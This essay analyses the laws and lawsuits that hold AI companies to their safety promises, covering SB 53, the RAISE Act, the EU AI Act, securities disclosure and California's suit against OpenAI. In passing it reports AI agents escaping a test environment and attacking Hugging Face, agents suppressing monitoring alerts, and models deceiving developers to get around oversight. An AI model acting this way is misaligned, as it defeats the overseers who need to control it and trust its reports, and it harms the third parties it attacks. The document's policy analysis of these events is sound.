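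Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but not to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. But the law requires only summaries of risk assessments, so a company can leave an awkward detail out of the summary without marking a redaction.

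A company must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody.

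The public won't see the incident reports, because they are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary of them that doesn't name the companies. Companies must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, which is also confidential. These summaries at least give someone outside the company information about models the public may not know exist.

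SB 53 gives a legal right to warn to employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. It protects them if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large companies must offer an anonymous internal channel, send the person who made the report monthly updates on their response, and share reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The law doesn't protect employees who tell a journalist, which was the hardest request in the 2024 letter on the right to warn.

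The bill became weaker as it moved through the legislature. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists changes that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith defence, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made the reports on internal use confidential. An earlier draft, described in another Assembly analysis, would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether companies followed their own policies, but the final law does not. Anthropic supported the bill.

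Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53's penalty clause, and no penalty has become public so far. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI denied it. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for hacking. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model misbehaving on its own. OpenAI argued that the framework required them only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence and benefited from the ambiguity. A law that holds a company to its own commitments gives it a reason to word them ambiguously.

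### New York and Europe

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original bill would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act drops that ban and follows SB 53 closely. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the act now uses SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, and that the amendments cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original amounts, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

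New York will be stricter than California in two ways. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days. The state's financial regulator will also have broad power to write rules as well as enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If companies exploit a vague term in the act, the regulator may be able to define it more tightly without waiting for a new law.

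The federal government may try to overturn both California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that on 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Companies can challenge disclosure laws too. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI sued over a different California law, arguing that its requirement to disclose information about training data destroys trade secrets. SB 53 would be harder to attack this way because it lets companies redact trade secrets.

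The European Union relies more on confidential reports. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025, and companies can follow a code of practice, published the month before, to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and show in some other way that it does.

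The safety chapter covers the most capable models. A company that follows it gives the EU's AI Office its safety framework and, normally before releasing a model, a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The AI Office receives these documents with almost nothing removed. The company must also have independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. The company has between two and fifteen days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. The public gets only summaries of the framework and the model reports, and only where publishing them would help people assess or reduce the risks.

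California's law therefore gives the public more information, while the EU's gives more to the regulator. The EU's regulator can see trade secrets and dangerous details without exposing them to rivals and attackers. But the public must rely on that regulator, the AI Office, to object if a company's report is unconvincing. The office could do little about such a report before 2 August 2026, when the European Commission, which it is part of, gained the power to fine these companies and restrict their models.

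### Eight minutes of revenue

The fines vary widely. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $127,000 a minute. The last column of the table shows how long the company would take to bring in the amount of each fine at that rate.

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum fine | Time for Anthropic to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
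| RAISE Act, from 2027 | New York's attorney general and financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 8 minutes, then 24 minutes |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of yearly worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more | 11 days |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | California's attorney general and some local prosecutors | $2,500 per violation | About 1 second |

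A single SB 53 fine would hardly influence a decision about a major launch. If a 90-day delay cost Anthropic $7.6 billion in revenue, as estimated earlier, each day would cost about $84 million. A company that skipped a test to launch one day sooner would gain far more than it lost, even if it were certain to be fined. The maximum European fine would be about $2 billion at Anthropic's current revenue, which might well change the decision.

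The number of violations matters as much as the fine for each. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a company that ignores its framework for a month has committed one violation or thirty. Small penalties can add up, as they have under California's consumer law. In 2022 an appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but the courts counted a large number of misleading brochures and other communications separately.

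Even a small fine comes with an investigation, in which the state can demand documents and question employees under oath. For a company that depends on secrecy, the investigation may be worse than the fine. Customers such as banks might also have rules against buying from a supplier that a court has found in violation of a safety law.

### Do penalties make companies promise less?

A company that can be punished for breaking a promise has a reason not to make it. Suppose a company is 80% sure that it can keep a promise to finish a certain test before every launch. With a $1 million fine for failing, the promise would cost $200,000 on average, which is trivial if the promise impresses even one large customer. With a $2 billion fine, it would cost $400 million on average, and the company's lawyers would probably remove it. So SB 53's fines are too small either to deter a big company from making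 a promise or to make it keep one.

Some companies have separated their legal commitments from their voluntary ones. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its duties under California's SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that can go further than the law. OpenAI published its own document for California in May 2026 and kept its older Preparedness Framework.

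This arrangement lets a company aim high in its voluntary policy and promise only what it is sure of in the binding document. A careful reader can compare the two, since a commitment that appears only in the voluntary policy is one the company didn't want a court to enforce. But people who assume that the best-known policy is the binding one can be misled. A company can also answer criticism about one document by citing the other. When critics complained that OpenAI hadn't published the risk tiers it had promised in its California document, the company pointed to the assessments it had made under the older framework.

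The voluntary policies are partly subject to law, because SB 53 bans misleading statements in anything a company publishes about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic said in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it was using a particular safeguard when it wasn't, the attorney general could sue, even though the policy isn't the company's legal framework. A promise is harder to sue over, because the company may have been sincere when it made the promise and changed its mind later.

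SB 53 probably had little to do with Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause, even though the decision came less than eight weeks after the law took effect. Anthropic had already moved its legal commitments into a separate document, and it gave competition as its main reason for dropping the pledge.

Fewer promises wouldn't necessarily be a loss, since a short list of commitments that a company will keep is more informative than a long list that it may not. But fewer promises do leave the public with less protection unless legislators set some of the standards themselves. SB 53 mostly doesn't set them, while the European code comes closer by requiring companies to define in advance how much risk they will accept and, in most cases, to bring in outside evaluators.

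### What Anthropic told investors

Investors can impose much larger penalties than state regulators can. Under American securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration documents contain a material falsehood or a misleading omission. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If investors bought $50 billion of shares and the price fell by 10% when a false safety claim came to light, they could seek about $5 billion, or 5,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

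Anthropic therefore had strong reasons to be frank in its prospectus. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes that the disclosures take up about 30% of the filing. They include a warning that Anthropic's public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation".

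A long list of dangers disclosed to investors is weak evidence of care, however, because it protects the company. If a model causes a disaster and the shares collapse, Anthropic can reply that it warned investors this might happen. A careless company would want that defence even more than a careful one. Lawyers for any AI company would write a similar list, because leaving a risk out would be legally riskier than including it.

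The warnings become more informative when a company has to reveal that something has already gone wrong. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, because it had warned them about security problems in general terms without disclosing a flaw it had already found in its social network, Google+. Alphabet later paid $350 million to settle. By the same reasoning, an AI company takes a legal risk if it warns that its models "could" escape its control when it knows they already have.

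Courts usually dismiss lawsuits over vague assurances such as "we take safety seriously", on the grounds that no reasonable investor would rely on them. But a specific claim, such as that a filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests, can cost the company money if it is false. A precise figure is therefore more credible in a prospectus than in an advertisement, while a vague assurance is not.

Securities law also protects investors rather than the public. Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that the prospectus covers the risks AI poses to Anthropic's shareholders but not the risks Anthropic's products pose to everyone else. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must report periodically on how it has served the people it affects, but Chakravorti criticizes the company for describing its efforts more than its results. He proposes a separate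 "Public Risk Statement", which would have to explain, for instance, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. This statement would be less credible than the prospectus unless someone could sue over false claims in it.

### California sues OpenAI

The most important test of legal liability for safety promises so far is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by assuring it that experimental models were tested under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped the test environment, failed to follow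 its own internal policies, and learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

Bonta relied on older laws. The front page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The nuisance claim helps the state because it doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised, so the company couldn't have avoided it by promising less. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists the state's demands: court orders to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger, $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, repayment of money OpenAI improperly obtained, and the surrender of any profits from the violations. The court orders and the surrender of profits could matter much more than the fines.

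The investigation has already revealed incidents that OpenAI had not made public. Xinhua reports that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, while it had publicly disclosed only 27, no more than about a third. Many of the others may have been minor, but outsiders can't tell. Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details, and the complaint describes its answers to subpoenas as mostly public information, blog posts and redacted descriptions of selected incidents.

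OpenAI objects that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesman who called the company's effort since July "extensive and transparent" and said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. Both sides may be partly right. OpenAI did publish far more about the attack than it had to, but the charge is mainly about what it said and did beforehand. If other labs have similar problems, that would be a good reason to investigate them too, but it does little to answer the claim that OpenAI misled people.

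The lawsuit may also make companies less candid. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's admission that agents it used internally had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A cautious lawyer at another lab might conclude that it is safer not to publish such findings. The state could follow aviation's example and go easier on companies that report problems promptly. SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential but doesn't provide for lighter treatment of the companies that file them.

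No court has yet ruled on the allegations. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta repeated them in his newsletter a week later, writing that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety". Cases like this can take years, and many end in a settlement where the company admits nothing. If this one does, the public may never learn whether OpenAI's statements about its tests were misleading.

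OpenAI also faces lawsuits from at least eight other states, mostly over harm to people who used ChatGPT. Florida's lawsuit, filed in June, includes a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation, names Sam Altman personally, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Suing an executive as well as the company could be a stronger deterrent, because a fine too small to affect OpenAI might still worry the person who approved the statement.

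### When the government keeps the secrets

A government that tests models before release can check a company's claims with powers that no private reviewer has. The United States now does some of this testing, but outsiders know very little about how. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order was explicitly not meant to require licences. But within weeks the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, and OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result as a licensing system in practice.

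The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Some of the secrecy is easy to justify. Officials who test whether a model can help design a nerve agent can't publish the questions, and some of what they know about weapons is classified. But these reasons don't explain why officials would need to hide which kinds of danger they test for, which models they have tested, or what happens when a model fails.

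Without those facts, government testing adds little to a company's credibility. If a company announces that officials examined its model and raised no objection, experts may have spent a month attacking the model, or nobody may have tested it at all. A careless company would gladly make the same announcement. Secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether officials are treating companies equally. If an administration delayed a company's model, the public would not know whether the model was dangerous or the company's chief executive had annoyed the president.

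A regulator can be more open than this. The Federal Reserve runs stress tests to estimate how large banks would cope with a severe recession, and it publishes the hypothetical recession and each bank's results, but not the banks' confidential data. An AI regulator could similarly publish which models it had tested, which categories of danger it had tested for, and whether it had asked for changes, while keeping the test questions and the models' answers secret.

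### Should the industry police itself?

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested an American-led standards body to test frontier models, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

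FINRA is a private nonprofit funded by its member firms. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. This is only partly self-regulation, because American law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

An industry body for AI could pay enough to hire people who understand frontier models, which governments often struggle to do, and it could update a test in weeks, while a legislature might need years. The companies also have a reason to watch one another, because a disaster at one lab would probably bring restrictions on all of them. American nuclear operators reasoned this way after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The institute doesn't publish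 its grades, but the chief executives of other operators see them, and an operator may pay more to insure a plant with a bad grade.

The chemical industry's experience was discouraging. Its American trade association launched a safety programme called Responsible Care after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme. At the time, the programme had no outside checks and no real penalties, so a company could join to improve its reputation and change very little.

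A self-regulatory body for AI would be especially easy for its members to dominate. FINRA oversees thousands of firms, and all of them need it. A body with three or four large members would depend on each of them for money and access, much as METR depends on Anthropic for access today. The members could also write standards that suit their own products and are expensive for smaller rivals to meet. Elon Musk has suggested that the labs, including Chinese ones, test one another's models. Competitors would at least want to find faults, but they would also have a reason to exaggerate them, and few companies would let a competitor study an unreleased model closely.

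Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that works on technology policy, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find problems but can't by themselves change how companies behave. She thinks they need agreed standards of measurement, a way to tell the right people about a failed test, a requirement to fix what they find, and clear responsibilities. Otherwise the evaluations could become "a checkbox exercise".

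Congress could make safety promises somewhat more credible. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that would require frontier labs to let outside evaluators work inside them. OpenAI's support is somewhat more persuasive than its voluntary programme, which it can end whenever it likes, because it would have to obey a law even after changing its mind. Still, the law would also bind OpenAI's rivals, so supporting it puts OpenAI at less of a disadvantage than acting alone. Anthropic privately showed members of Congress a draft bill that would have let labs pay their own evaluators and would have set a high bar for blocking a model. Neither proposal has become law.

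In September Sam Altman welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety, as Huamani and Chan reported. He is right that the companies could begin testing to a shared standard immediately, and a year of published results would help legislators see which tests work. But a voluntary body couldn't stop a company from walking out and launching its model the next day, whereas a brokerage that FINRA expels can no longer sell securities to the public.
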